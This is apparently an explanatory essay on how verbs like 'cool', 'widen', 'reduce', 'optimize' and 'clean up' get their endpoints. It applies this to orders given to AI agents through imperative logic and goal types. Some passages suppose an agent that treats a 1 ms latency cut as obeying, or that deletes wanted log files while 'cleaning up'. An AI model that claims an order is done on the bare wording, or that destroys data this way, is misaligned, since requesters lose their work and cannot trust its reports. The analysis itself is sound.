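McNally adds evidence from the verb "finish", which combines well only with descriptions that have an endpoint. One can finish making a fire but not, in the relevant sense, finish sleeping. She found ordinary uses of "finish" with degree achievements whose endpoints lie well short of any maximum. In instructions for a model of a cell, gelatin will "finish hardening" around pieces of fruit and candy, though nobody expects it to become as hard as possible. Fruit can finish drying and still be leathery. In a novel, a woman finished sharpening her pencil before answering a question, although sharpness has no maximum.

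These examples are a problem for Kennedy and Levin, who explain the endpoint of "cool" as part of the verb's conventional meaning. Their explanation may work for soup cooling to room temperature, but it is much less plausible for another of McNally's examples, in which a winemaker finishes sweetening a wine by adding sugar until it suits their taste. The right sweetness differs from one drinker to another, so no single degree could be part of the meaning of "sweeten". McNally concludes that the convention, if there is one, can only be that the standard must suit the situation.

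Schindler thinks this conclusion is too broad to assess, and adds that listeners could infer the standard each time even if no convention fixes it. But in saying so, Schindler concedes much of McNally's point that the adjective's scale doesn't determine whether the verb has an endpoint.

McNally's other evidence is "awaken". Wakefulness has a scale with both a minimum and a maximum, since a baby can be more awake than his sister, or fully awake. Kennedy and Levin's analysis therefore predicts an atelic reading of "the baby awoke", "the baby became more awake", but the sentence has no such reading. It means that the baby was not awake and then was, and it can't describe a baby who was already awake and became livelier.

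Schindler replies that listeners prefer the telic reading whenever the scale has a maximum, so they never choose the atelic one. But a preference should give way when the context opposes it, as it does when someone says that a shirt dried for a few minutes, and "awaken" stays telic even in such contexts. The reply also misplaces the endpoint. If the standard for the verb were the maximum, a baby would have to be fully awake to have woken up, but a baby who opens his eyes and is still half asleep has woken up.

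### Fixing a level in advance

In McNally's own account, a verb of change has an endpoint only if people can settle, before they look at the event, what level the change must reach. That level may lie anywhere on the scale. "Full" has such a level even though it need not be the maximum, since a full wine glass is typically only about half full by volume. The level applies to wine glasses in general, so people don't have to compare several glasses to find out which are full. "Old", like "tall", has no such level because it depends on a comparison group, and a 45-year-old may be impossible to classify.

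This helps explain the contrast between "cool" and "widen", which Kearns had described but not fully accounted for. Kearns noticed that "the soup is almost cool" is fine, while "the gap is almost wide" and "the hole is only just deep" are strange unless they mean "almost wide enough" and "only just deep enough". The lower boundary of "wide" seems too indefinite for words like "almost" to refer to, so it is also of little use as an endpoint. McNally suggests that this is because width and depth lack the kind of reference point that coolness and darkness have. People can judge coolness against body temperature or the temperature of the room, and the darkness of a room by how hard it is to see.

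People may also rarely need to talk about things becoming wide. In a corpus of 450 million words, McNally found about 4,900 uses of "widen" but only three of "become wide", all about eyes. There were nearly 3,400 uses of "deepen" and seven of "become deep". As she notes, these figures are only suggestive. A phrase may be rare because the event is rare, or because English speakers prefer another wording. But the eye examples fit her theory, since "his eyes widened" easily suggests that they became wide, and people know how wide surprised eyes are.

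Speakers don't entirely agree about "widen" either. A reviewer of Kearns's paper accepted "the gap widened in a few minutes" as a statement of how long the widening took. Kearns then imagined a gap in some rocks that is really a secret entrance, which machinery opens until large vehicles can get through. The sentence sounded awkward to her even with that clear limit.

### Endpoints that leave the road narrow

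In "The construction company took one year to widen the road", another of McNally's examples, the endpoint is reached when the road is wider than before by the amount the company intended. The work took a year and was then complete, so the description is telic. The road may still be narrow, and it need not be as wide as possible. The speaker may not know the intended amount, but can assume that the company does. The same goes for "They haven't finished deepening the port yet", which doesn't imply that the port will ever be deep.

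Schindler separates endpoints from endstates. Her example "dirty" has the standard endstate without an endpoint, while McNally's road example has an endpoint without the standard endstate. Schindler's analysis rules out the second combination, because it treats a verb as telic only if its standard is the maximum of its scale, and an object that has reached the maximum must also meet the standard for the adjective.

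Yet one of her examples seems to have this combination. She accepts "He has shortened his speech but it's still very long", and she grants that shortening a speech almost always means getting it down to a set length. A speaker with a 40-minute limit who cuts a two-hour speech to 40 minutes has finished shortening it, and the audience may still find it long. Schindler would say that the limit comes from the context and is not part of what "shorten" means. Kearns could similarly attribute the road's endpoint to the plan of works. Both replies preserve a theory of what the verb itself contributes, but they leave the sentence, as people use it, with an endpoint that neither the scale nor the adjective supplies.

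Linguists still disagree about whether the endpoint of "darken" is the maximum, with some tolerance, or a lower standard, and about whether the endpoint of "cool" is stored with the verb or worked out each time. It is also unclear whether an intended amount of change, as with the road, belongs in the same theory as the other endpoints. Most of the evidence is the judgements of the linguists in the dispute, and Schindler, who relied largely on her own, calls for a study with many more speakers. On the evidence so far, Kearns and McNally have the stronger case about where endpoints can lie, because their opponents repeatedly have to add imprecision or special conventions to reach the same results.

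### Working out a standard from expectations

If speakers don't state the standard, listeners must have some way of estimating it. In 2013, Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a probabilistic model of how listeners might do this. The model is about adjectives, but if telic "cool" means "become cool", the standard listeners infer for the adjective is also the verb's endpoint.

Suppose a listener hears that a bowl of soup is cool. From experience, the listener expects 20% of bowls to be at 80 °C, 50% at 60 °C, 20% at 40 °C and 10% at 20 °C. A bowl counts as cool if it is no warmer than some standard, which could be any of these four temperatures. Initially, the listener considers all four standards equally likely.

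The listener then considers how likely a speaker would be to use the word under each standard. Speakers in the model prefer informative words, but speaking also has a cost. If a share *p* of all bowls counts as cool, then learning that a bowl is cool makes each temperature that remains possible 1/*p* times as likely as before. The model raises 1/*p* to a power that represents how strongly speakers care about being informative, and divides the result by the cost of speaking. Saying nothing has a score of 1. With 4 for the power and 50 for the cost, both chosen here only for illustration, a speaker whose soup meets the standard calls it cool with probability

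> (1/*p*)⁴/50 ÷ [(1/*p*)⁴/50 + 1] = 1 / (1 + 50*p*⁴)

For each standard, the listener multiplies this probability by *p*, the chance that the soup meets the standard, to find how well that standard explains what the speaker said. The listener then divides each product by the sum of all four to get the probabilities in the last column.

| Standard for "cool" | *p* | Speaker says "cool" | Product | Probability of this standard |
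|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C or below | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 5% |
| 60 °C or below | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.037 | 10% |
| 40 °C or below | 0.3 | 0.712 | 0.214 | 58% |
| 20 °C or below | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 27% |

A standard of 80 °C is unlikely because every bowl would meet it, so there would be no point in saying that the soup had cooled. A standard of 20 °C would make the word very informative, but few bowls are that cold. The best guess is 40 °C, though the listener remains far from certain, which fits with how people can disagree about whether soup has cooled yet.

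The result depends on expectations about the object. If the listener expects the same four percentages for glasses of beer at 20, 14, 8 and 4 °C, the same calculation gives 8 °C as the most likely standard. This agrees with Kearns's observation that cool soup may be at room temperature or above, while a cool drink is below it.

The model can also produce a standard at the top of a scale. With the numbers used here, the product is largest when about 29% of objects meet the standard. If more than 29% of bags are completely empty, the most likely standard for "empty" is complete emptiness, because any looser standard would count even more bags as empty. Lassiter and Goodman similarly explain the difference between adjectives like "tall" and adjectives like "full" by noting that many objects are exactly at the end of a closed scale, whereas few people are at any one exact height. Kennedy's Interpretive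 Economy makes the endpoint the standard as a matter of principle, but in this model it is the standard only if enough objects reach it.

However, the model doesn't explain why "widen" tends not to have an endpoint. Given expectations about how wide gaps are, it produces a most likely standard for "wide", just as it does for "cool". Something else must stop listeners from using that standard with the verb, whether it is the lack of a reference point that McNally describes or the fact that few gaps ever cross the standard. The model also doesn't cover the widened road, where the listener has to guess what the company was trying to achieve rather than what people call wide.

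"Clean" is a useful test of how much standards vary with context. Merle Weicker and Petra Schulz gave adults and children aged three to five a picture-selection task with "clean" and "dirty". Both groups used a fixed standard at the minimum or maximum of the scale, with no borderline cases and no effect of context. McNally, however, cites Foppolo and Panzeri's *Do Children Know when their Room Counts as Clean?* (2013), alongside her own work, for counterexamples to the idea that fixed standards always lie at the end of a scale. Her wine glass example suggests how a standard can be fixed in one respect and variable in another. The level that counts as full is different for wine glasses and coffee mugs, but it doesn't depend on which other wine glasses are on the table. Similarly, a child's bedroom and an operating theatre could have different standards for "clean", even if neither standard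 changes when the room next door is dirtier.

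## What reduce, optimize and clean up each leave open

An agent told to reduce checkout latency, optimize a database query or clean up a folder isn't told when the work is done. The usual tests still distinguish the three verbs. The table adds McNally's test with "finish". Linguists mostly use everyday examples of such verbs, like "cool" and "widen", so the judgements here are new applications of their tests and rest on intuition.

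| Test | reduce latency | optimize the query | clean up the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in an hour" | Odd without a target, unless it means "after an hour" | Fine | Fine |
| "for an hour" | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| "is V-ing" entails "has V-ed" | Yes | Only if any improvement counts | Only if "cleaner" is enough |
| "finished V-ing" | Odd without a target | Fine | Fine |
| "but not completely" | Odd | Fine | Fine |

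"Reduce" behaves like "lengthen", while "optimize" and "clean up" look more like "straighten". But these two verbs get their apparent endpoints from different sources, and neither endpoint is certain.

### Less than before

"They reduced latency" entails only that latency fell. Rappaport Hovav (2006), in *Lexicalized Meaning and the Internal Temporal Structure of Events*, gives the general rule that past-tense verbs whose scales have many degrees entail some change along the scale, but not a change all the way to the end. Verbs like "die" and "reach" are different because their scales have only two points, so the smallest possible change is also the whole change. A team can reduce latency a bit and then reduce it some more, which isn't possible with reaching a summit.

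Costs and latency can't fall below zero, but English has another verb, "eliminate", for bringing them to zero. "They eliminated the errors completely" is fine, while "they reduced the errors completely" is strange. "Slow" is similar. Cappelle and Chauvin (2010), in *Interprétations aspectuelles des verbes à particule en anglais*, suggest that a lorry's slowing down can have an endpoint because there is a minimum speed, whereas the Earth's warming up has none. However, a lorry is very slow at 1 km/h and no longer slow at zero, since it has stopped. People add that endpoint in separate words, as in "slowed to a stop".

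Sometimes the verb's object supplies the endpoint. A pupil who reduces 12/18 to 6/9 hasn't finished reducing the fraction, because by convention reducing ends at the lowest terms, 2/3. Civardi and Bertinetto (2015), in *The Semantics of Degree Verbs and the Telicity Issue*, make a similar point about "widen": widening a hole has no natural limit, but widening an angle does. Latency has neither a geometrical limit, as an angle does, nor a conventional lowest form, as a fraction does.

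Civardi and Bertinetto still count verbs such as "increase", "improve" and "lower" as telic, and they support this with a small calculation. Each sentence gets two values. The first, *r*, is 1 if the sentence presents the event as a whole ("they lowered the price") and an indefinite value between 0 and 1 if it presents the event in progress ("they were lowering the price"). The second, Δ, is the amount of change. The description is telic if the product has a definite value:

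> *d* = *r* × Δ

In "they were lowering the price", *r* and *d* are both indefinite. In "they lowered the price for an hour", the amount of change is indefinite. But "they lowered the price" describes a whole event with some definite change, even if nobody mentions the amount, so it is telic. Civardi and Bertinetto call the point reached a "contingent telos", as opposed to the maximum of a scale.

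By this calculation, a fall from 480 ms to 479 ms reaches a contingent endpoint, and so does a fall to 400 ms. Like Bertinetto and Squartini's earlier argument, the calculation gives an agent no reason to stop at one figure rather than another.

### The best available option

"Optimize" comes from "optimal", which means the best of the available options. If the aim is low latency, an option *x* is optimal when

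> latency(*x*) ≤ latency(*y*) for every permitted option *y*

This is a real endpoint, since nothing permitted is better. But it depends on what is being measured and on which options the constraints permit. Suppose the shop pays $1,500 a month for its current machine and could replace it with one of three others:

- Machine A would bring latency to 350 ms for $1,200 a month.
- Machine B would bring it to 310 ms for $1,900.
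- Machine C would bring it to 240 ms for $3,500.

B is optimal for latency with a budget of $2,000, and C is optimal with a budget of $4,000. If the supplier then offers a machine with a latency of 280 ms for $1,800, B is no longer optimal even with the smaller budget, although nothing about B has changed. Whether a shirt is dry, by contrast, doesn't depend on how dry other shirts are.

It can also be hard to tell when the optimum has been reached. You can tell that a shirt is dry by touching it, but to know that a set-up is optimal, you have to know that no untried set-up is better. A database with 20 on/off settings has 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years. Sometimes a proof makes the search unnecessary. If every checkout has to wait 150 ms for a bank's reply, latency can't fall below 150 ms, so a set-up that achieves 150 ms is optimal. Without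 such a limit, a series of failed attempts to improve a set-up doesn't prove that it is optimal.

In ordinary use, "optimize" often means little more than "improve". "We optimized the query, but there may be a faster version" is not a contradiction, and engineers can optimize the same query again a month later. The verb therefore doesn't require its object to become optimal, whereas on Kearns's account of "darken", a sky that has finished darkening must at least be dark.

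"Optimize" can mean even less than that. "We optimized the query, but now it's slower" is a normal complaint, whereas "we reduced latency, but now it's higher" makes sense only if latency fell and then rose again. "Optimize" can evidently describe a procedure as well as its result. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can optimize a function in two seconds because it works through a list of transformations and then stops, without establishing that no faster version exists. Filip's *Events and Maximalization* gives a similar example, in which the steps of a doctor's examination of a patient can determine when it is over. So "optimize" suggests a more demanding endpoint than "reduce" but guarantees less about the result.

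### Does "up" mark completion?

"Clean up" seems to get an endpoint from both of its words. "Clean" has a closed scale, and many linguists have held that particles, short words like "up" and "out" that combine with verbs, show that an action is complete. Cappelle and Chauvin trace this idea back to Jacob Grimm, who in 1824 compared German prefixed verbs to the Slavic verbs that present an action as a whole. The idea also appears in J. M. Coetzee's novel *Disgrace*, where a teacher remembers explaining the difference between "drink" and "drink up".

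The standard evidence that "up" supplies an endpoint is a pair like "I drank tea for an hour" and "I drank up my tea in 30 seconds". But these sentences differ in their objects as well as their verbs. "I drank my tea in 30 seconds" is also fine, so the endpoint could come from "my tea" alone.

*The aspectual function of particles in phrasal verbs* (Walková, 2013) avoided this problem by varying only the particle. Walková took 100 verbs with particles from a corpus of British conversation and compared sentences such as "Peter closed his business" and "Peter closed his business down". For each version, she tested whether the action could be stopped and whether it could be finished. Ten native speakers from a pool of 128 judged each sentence. The particle made a statistically significant difference on at least one test for only 14 of the 100 verbs.

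Ten of the verbs contained "up", including "use up", and only "grow up" was among the 14. "Clean out" showed no significant difference either, and "clean up" was not in the sample. With ten judgements per sentence, the survey could detect only large effects; a drop from ten acceptances to six would not have counted as significant. Speakers also disagreed a lot, partly because some tried to imagine a situation in which an odd sentence would make sense. The survey therefore can't rule out a weak effect of "up", but it is good evidence that the particle is not a reliable sign of completion.

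Walková finds that particles can affect endpoints indirectly, by limiting which objects a verb accepts. One can "eat up an apple" or "eat up the apples", but hardly "eat up apples", so "eat up" is used with a set quantity. "Clean up" has no such restriction, so volunteers can "clean up beaches" all summer.

Cappelle and Chauvin distinguish several uses of "up". In "eat up your soup", it goes with total consumption. In "the Earth is warming up", it goes with a gradual increase with no endpoint. They put "clean up" in a third group, which they call resultative, along with "wash up", "fix up" and "block up". These verbs describe something reaching an effective new state, which may or may not be final. A pipe that has blocked up need not be completely blocked, as long as it is blocked enough for people to say so. Similarly, listeners who hear that a kitchen has been cleaned up expect a noticeable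 result, but not necessarily a spotless kitchen.

The particle also affects the kind of cleaning people have in mind. Walková glosses "clean up" as tidying a place and "clean out" as cleaning the inside of a room or container. Cappelle and Chauvin add that "out" often suggests going through every part of something. "Clean out the folder" would then be a request for a more thorough job than "clean up the folder", and could easily mean emptying it.

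### How much of it, and how clean?

Even if "clean up" has an endpoint, someone can fall short of it in two ways. Filip's example, "John washed three windows", involves one scale for how many windows are clean and another for how clean each window is. One can add without contradiction that he washed them for an hour and got only one clean, or that none of them became completely clean. By contrast, "Mary ate three sandwiches, but only finished two" is close to a contradiction. On Filip's analysis, the sentence about the windows entails only some change on one or both of its scales.

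An agent told to clean up 12 folders could remove the obvious rubbish from all 12, or clean three perfectly and leave the other nine alone. Both are partial results, and the meaning of "clean up" doesn't determine which is better. The instruction needs separate phrases to specify how much has to be cleaned ("all 12 folders") and how clean each folder has to be ("until no duplicate files remain").

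"Clean" has a closed scale, but it also leaves open whether the endpoint was reached. Filip quotes a computer user who wrote, "I cleaned my system and still found file fragments". The user evidently expected cleaning to remove the fragments, but still claimed to have cleaned the system. Rappaport Hovav found similar examples with "empty", including one about someone who emptied a dishwasher a little, did some exercises and then emptied it some more.

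Such sentences have two explanations. The speaker might be using a relaxed standard, on which a nearly empty dishwasher counts as empty, or might be describing a process with no endpoint. Rappaport Hovav suggests that "some more" can help to distinguish them. If a glass already counts as full, it should be odd to say that someone filled it some more. She is not sure that this test works in general, but it is useful. Someone who says "I cleaned up the kitchen, then cleaned it up some more" was probably not treating the first result as the endpoint.

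Civardi and Bertinetto propose that relaxed standards allow a range of acceptable results just below the maximum, with the endpoint at the lower edge of the range. People agree that someone has eaten an apple even if the core is left, and that a dissertation is practically finished when only a few footnotes are missing. They admit that the exact position of the endpoint can be a matter of personal choice, though a dissertation that lacks most of its footnotes clearly falls outside the range. Cleaning up a kitchen or a folder presumably allows such a range too, and two people who share a kitchen may disagree about where its lower edge is.

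"Clean up" can leave open a more basic question, which is whether its object should still exist afterward. Cleaning up a kitchen leaves the kitchen in place, but cleaning up a spill removes the spill. "Clean up the logs" can therefore mean putting the log files in order or deleting them. These readings have different endpoints, and an agent that wrongly chooses deletion could complete the task as it understood it and still destroy files the user wanted to keep.

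### "Costs" and "the March cloud bill"

Plural nouns without "the" or a number, such as "costs", "files" and "bugs", usually leave an instruction without an endpoint. Civardi and Bertinetto point out that "eat apples" has no endpoint even if the person finishes each apple, because the number of apples is unspecified. Similarly, an agent could clean up each file perfectly without finishing the task of cleaning up files.

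Context can supply the missing quantity. Filip compares "John found fleas on his dog", which goes with "for six weeks", and "John found actors for his new play", which goes with "in six weeks". A play has a certain number of parts, so the search ends when the last part is filled, but a dog doesn't determine how many fleas there are to find. "Fix bugs" normally has no set endpoint either, though after a meeting about five particular bugs it can mean fixing those five.

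The plural in "reduce costs" also makes it unclear what has to fall. If hosting becomes $200 cheaper and storage $300 more expensive, the agent has reduced some costs but raised the total. "Reduce the March cloud bill" avoids this by naming a single total, but it still doesn't specify how far it should fall.

It also leaves the starting figure unclear. Suppose February's bill was $9,000, the forecast for March was $10,000, and the March bill comes to $9,500. The agent has reduced the bill compared with the forecast but not compared with February. The end of March limits the time for making savings but doesn't set an endpoint for the reduction.

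### When improving one thing makes another worse

Rappaport Hovav defines a scale as having only one attribute, such as latency. But even "reduce" can leave the attribute unclear. Civardi and Bertinetto note that "increase" can concern number, volume, weight or intensity, and "reduce the logs" could mean keeping fewer files, smaller files or less detailed ones. Once the attribute is clear, any two results can be ranked on it.

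"Improve the service" is harder because a service can be better in one respect and worse in another. Compared with the current machine, which has a latency of 480 ms and costs $1,500 a month, machine A is both faster and cheaper, so it is an improvement on both counts. B and C are faster but dearer. Whether they are improvements depends on how much the shop would pay for speed. If each millisecond saved is worth *v* dollars a month, the monthly gain from a new machine is

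> *v* × (480 − new latency) − (new cost − 1,500)

The best machine changes with *v*:

| Machine | Gain if *v* = $3 | Gain if *v* = $20 | Gain if *v* = $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 350 ms, $1,200 | **$690** | $2,900 | $4,200 |
| B: 310 ms, $1,900 | $110 | **$3,000** | $4,700 |
| C: 240 ms, $3,500 | −$1,280 | $2,800 | **$5,200** |

Each of the three machines is optimal for some shop. Economists call such options Pareto optimal, because no other available option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The current machine isn't Pareto optimal, because A is both faster and cheaper. An order to "optimize the service" therefore gives a reason to replace the current machine, but no reason to choose one new machine over another until somebody decides how much speed is worth.

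"Reduce latency" avoids this difficulty only because it covers nothing but latency. Switching to C reduces latency whatever else it makes worse. "Improve" takes those drawbacks into account but leaves open how much weight they should have. "Clean up" can have the same problem when cleanliness has several parts. Merging duplicate folders, for instance, makes a disk neater, but people may find it harder to locate files where they expect them.

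### Six verbs side by side

"Simplify" resembles "reduce" in everyday use, since a form with 11 questions instead of 12 is already simpler, but algebraic expressions often have a conventional simplest form. Simplicity can also be measured in several ways, and a shorter program may be harder to read. "Tidy" is closer to "clean up". One can tidy a room for an hour and give up, but "I've tidied the room, though it isn't tidy" sounds like admitting that the job isn't finished. The table gives the usual readings when no target has been set.

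| Verb | What it guarantees | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| reduce | Less of something than before | A worthwhile reduction | How much less, and at what cost to other things |
| improve | Better than before in some respect, or on balance | A noticeable difference | How much better, in which respects, and how to weigh them |
| optimize | An attempt to improve something, usually with some success | The best available result | The measure, the permitted options, and how far to search |
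| simplify | Simpler than before in some respect | Nothing needlessly complicated remains | Which kind of simplicity, and what must stay unchanged |
| clean up | Less dirt or disorder in at least part of the object | The whole object is acceptably clean | How much to clean, how clean to make it, and what to remove |
| tidy | Less disorder than before | The object now counts as tidy | Whose standard of tidiness applies, and whether it covers hidden parts such as cupboards |

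## When an order to reduce or improve has been carried out

"The soup cooled" is true or false, but "Cool the soup" is neither. Linguists have studied the endpoints of verbs like "cool" almost entirely through statements about past events. To apply their results to orders, we need a rule that connects what someone was told to do with what they later did. The obvious rule leads to an odd result:

1. You have obeyed an order to V as soon as "you V-ed" is true.
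2. "You reduced latency" is true after any reduction.
3. Therefore, an agent that cuts checkout latency from 480 ms to 479 ms has obeyed the order to reduce it.

Hardly any engineer who gave the order would accept this conclusion, so it is worth finding out where the argument goes wrong.

### What it takes to satisfy an order

Philosophers who study imperatives describe them by their satisfaction conditions, much as they describe statements by what would make them true. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, Vranas (2008) uses "prescription" for what an imperative sentence expresses, whether a command, a request or an instruction, and models it as a pair of propositions that can't both be true. The prescription is satisfied if the first is true and violated if the second is. For "close the window", the first proposition is that you close the window and the second is that you don't.

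A conditional order can also be neither satisfied nor violated. When an engineer tells the agent to restart the server if latency goes above 500 ms, and latency never does, the agent has neither obeyed nor disobeyed. Vranas calls such an order "avoided".

The definition doesn't show which pair of propositions a particular sentence expresses. In Vranas's example, someone barks "get out!" at a person who is already leaving and who takes no notice of the order. The words can mean only that the person is to get out, in which case the order is satisfied, or that the person is to get out because of the order, in which case it isn't.

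"Reduce latency" has a similar ambiguity. If traffic drops overnight and latency falls to 430 ms by itself, the agent hasn't reduced it. If the agent had already scheduled an upgrade that brings latency down, it has reduced latency, but not because of the order. An engineer who only wants a faster checkout may accept either outcome, but one who is testing whether the agent follows instructions will not. So the rule that "you V-ed" is enough doesn't follow from the idea of a satisfaction condition and needs its own defence.

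### Is it enough that "you V-ed" is true?

The rule works well for telic descriptions. Someone told to draw a circle has obeyed once "you drew a circle" is true, provided the drawing came after the order.

The rule that an order has been carried out once the matching past-tense sentence is true fails for many atelic orders. If a parent tells a child "wait here" and the child walks off after two seconds, "you waited here" is true, but the child has disobeyed. The same goes for "stir the sauce" and "watch the baby". Atelic descriptions become true long before most such orders have been carried out. "Reduce latency" is also atelic, so the rule is unreliable for the kind of order in the argument.

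A defender of the rule could answer that "wait here" is short for "wait here until I come back". The rule gives the right result for this longer order, because "you waited here until I came back" is not true after two seconds. But "reduce latency" could also be short for something longer, such as "reduce latency until customers stop abandoning the checkout", and a 1 ms cut doesn't make the longer description true. The argument therefore works only if "reduce latency" has its full intended meaning in one premise and its dictionary meaning in the other.

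There is stronger support for the claim that "you reduced latency" is true after any reduction. It follows from Kennedy and Levin's analysis of verbs with open scales. It also fits how an engineer would naturally complain at 479 ms, "you've hardly reduced it", which implies that there was a reduction. Latency might vary by 10 ms from one day to the next, in which case a reading of 479 ms wouldn't show that anything had changed. That would be a reason to doubt that there was a reduction, but not that a tiny one would count.

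### Understanding an order through its purpose

Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about rules. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. As his critic Lon Fuller understood him, Hart held that a word like "vehicle" has a core of standard instances, to which a judge can apply the rule without asking what the rule is for. On this reading, the judge has to consider the rule's purpose only in doubtful cases, such as a tricycle.

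Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on purpose. A noisy car is an easy case only because admitting it would defeat any likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or safety. He asked what Hart would say about a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, notes that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but that Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule should exclude it.

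In another example that bears directly on "improve", Fuller imagined finding a rule with the end missing, "All improvements must be promptly reported to". Without the ending, "improvement" means almost nothing. If the missing words are "the head nurse", it refers to patients getting better, and if they are "the Town Planning Authority", it refers to building work. Fuller argued that knowing the general setting isn't enough either, because readers also ask what good the rule is supposed to do. The answer affects how they understand the other words too, including how detailed a report has to be and whether "a lot better" would do.

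The same approach explains why a 1 ms cut can be enough in one situation and not in another. If the shop is losing customers who get tired of waiting, a cut that nobody can notice is useless. If the engineer only wants to know whether a new cache has any effect, a small but repeatable drop is enough. Hart's distinction is less helpful here, because a fall to 479 ms is a clear case of reducing but may still not be what the engineer ordered.

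However, purpose can't replace the words altogether. Fuller describes two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One is a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train, and the other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger and fine the other man without betraying the law. This is harder to accept for orders. Suppose the agent adds a progress bar and customers stop leaving, but latency is still 480 ms. This may serve the shop's purpose, but the agent has not reduced latency, and an engineer who checks the figure could fairly complain. The truck example also depends on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", since without it there would be no conflict between the rule and its purpose. So it is safer to use purpose to choose among the results that the words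 allow.

The purpose of an order also may not determine a target figure. If the purpose of reducing latency is to keep customers, and every 10 ms saved keeps a few more, there is no level at which that purpose is fully served.

We could also say that the agent that cut latency by 1 ms obeyed a badly worded order. Goddard, in *A logic and semantics for imperatives*, reports Anthony Kenny's proposal that an order is "satisfactory" if obeying it would fulfil the wishes the speaker means to express. On this view, the agent satisfied "reduce latency" at 479 ms, but the order was never satisfactory. That seems right if the agent couldn't have known what the engineer wanted. But if it could easily have worked this out, the fault is the agent's, because people who give short orders rely on others to know what they want.

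Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, also separates obeying an order from having a reason to obey it. You obey "Surrender!" if you surrender, but the order is binding only if you have a reason to surrender. An agent told to reduce latency satisfies the bare wording by cutting it from 480 ms to 479 ms, but it still has a reason to continue because the reason for reducing latency is almost as strong as before.

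### Three readings of "reduce latency"

An order to reduce latency has at least three readings, each with its own condition for having been obeyed.

| Reading | Condition for having obeyed | At 479 ms | At 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reduction | Latency is lower than at the start | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Unstated standard | Latency has come down as far as the requester wanted | Probably not obeyed | Obeyed if 300 ms is low enough |
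| Standing duty | The agent goes on reducing latency for as long as the duty lasts | Obeyed so far | Obeyed so far |

The some-reduction reading suits a trial, as with the new cache. The standing-duty reading suits a job description, since an employee hired "to reduce waste" doesn't expect the task to end. For a single task, an unstated standard is usually the most sensible reading. It explains why the requester can complain about a tiny cut but also say, at some point, "that's enough". The standard may be a level or an amount of change, as with the road that the company widened by as much as it had planned. The agent has to infer the standard from context.

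### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

Computer scientists had to make similar distinctions long before language models existed, because programs that pursue goals need a rule for giving them up. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) sets out conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. It defines an achievement goal as something the agent believes is false now and wants to be true later, and a maintenance goal as something the agent believes is already true and wants to keep true. An agent committed to an achievement goal keeps that goal until it believes that it has achieved it or never can.

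van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, reviewed the types of goal in use and gave them a common definition. A goal represents the courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. They wrote the types in temporal logic, in which ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always". If φ is "latency is below 300 ms", the main types are:

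- **Achievement**, ◇φ: latency is below 300 ms at some point.
- **Maintenance**, □φ: latency is always below 300 ms.
- **Maintenance for a limited time**, φ U ψ: latency stays below 300 ms until ψ happens, for example until a sale ends.
- **Reactive maintenance**, □(¬φ → ◇φ): whenever latency is not below 300 ms, it is below 300 ms again at some later point.

They also describe perform goals, which are goals to carry out an action rather than reach a state. A compiler that optimizes code by working through a fixed list of transformations has a perform goal.

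*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) illustrates reactive maintenance with a robot that refuels whenever its fuel drops below a threshold. With a proactive maintenance goal, the robot would instead act to keep its fuel from dropping that low.

These types differ in whether an agent can know, while it is working, that it has succeeded or failed. One reading below 300 ms shows that it has achieved ◇φ. One reading above 300 ms shows that it has failed at □φ, but it can never know that it has succeeded, since latency could still rise tomorrow. With reactive maintenance it can't know whether it has succeeded or failed, because a repair that hasn't happened yet could always come later. In practice, such an order needs a time limit for repairs, such as an hour.

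On the some-reduction and unstated-standard readings, "reduce latency" expresses an achievement goal. The readings differ only in φ, the condition to be achieved, which is "latency is below 480 ms" on the some-reduction reading and "latency is low enough" on the unstated-standard reading. An agent whose goal is ◇(latency < 480 ms) is right to drop it at 479 ms. The problem of a missing endpoint seldom arose in the early agent programs because a programmer had to write φ before the program could run.

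The standing duty is less like a maintenance goal than it first appears. Keeping latency below 300 ms preserves a state, while a duty to keep reducing latency requires that for every level *x* the agent reaches, it later reaches a lower one:

> □(latency = *x* → ◇(latency < *x*)), for every *x*

If latency counts only in whole milliseconds and can't fall below 150 ms, the agent can make at most 330 reductions from 480 ms before the duty becomes impossible. If fractions count, the agent can fulfil the duty forever and achieve almost nothing. It could cut 1 ms, then half a millisecond, then a quarter, and so on, without ever cutting more than 2 ms in total. A sensible standing duty must therefore be to keep latency below a certain level, look for worthwhile savings every month, or do something similar, and both of these examples again need a standard.

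### Softgoals

All the goals above require φ to be either true or false at any moment. Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system should do before others build it, found that many of their clients' goals didn't meet this requirement. A client might want a system to be fast, secure or easy to use without being able to say what would count as success. In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed a way of working with such goals, which became known as softgoals.

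A softgoal is a goal with no clear-cut criterion for when it is satisfied. Mylopoulos and his colleagues borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisfice", meaning to settle for something good enough. A softgoal is satisficed when there is enough evidence for it and little against it. If the softgoal is "checkout should be fast", a fall from 480 ms to 300 ms would count as evidence for it, and long delays on older phones would count against it.

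A softgoal resembles an unstated standard but has no exact cutoff. If the unstated standard is 300 ms, then 299 ms succeeds and 301 ms fails, and the agent has to find that level. A softgoal probably describes many real requests better, since an engineer who is happy with 295 ms would rarely reject 305 ms. However, the agent still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

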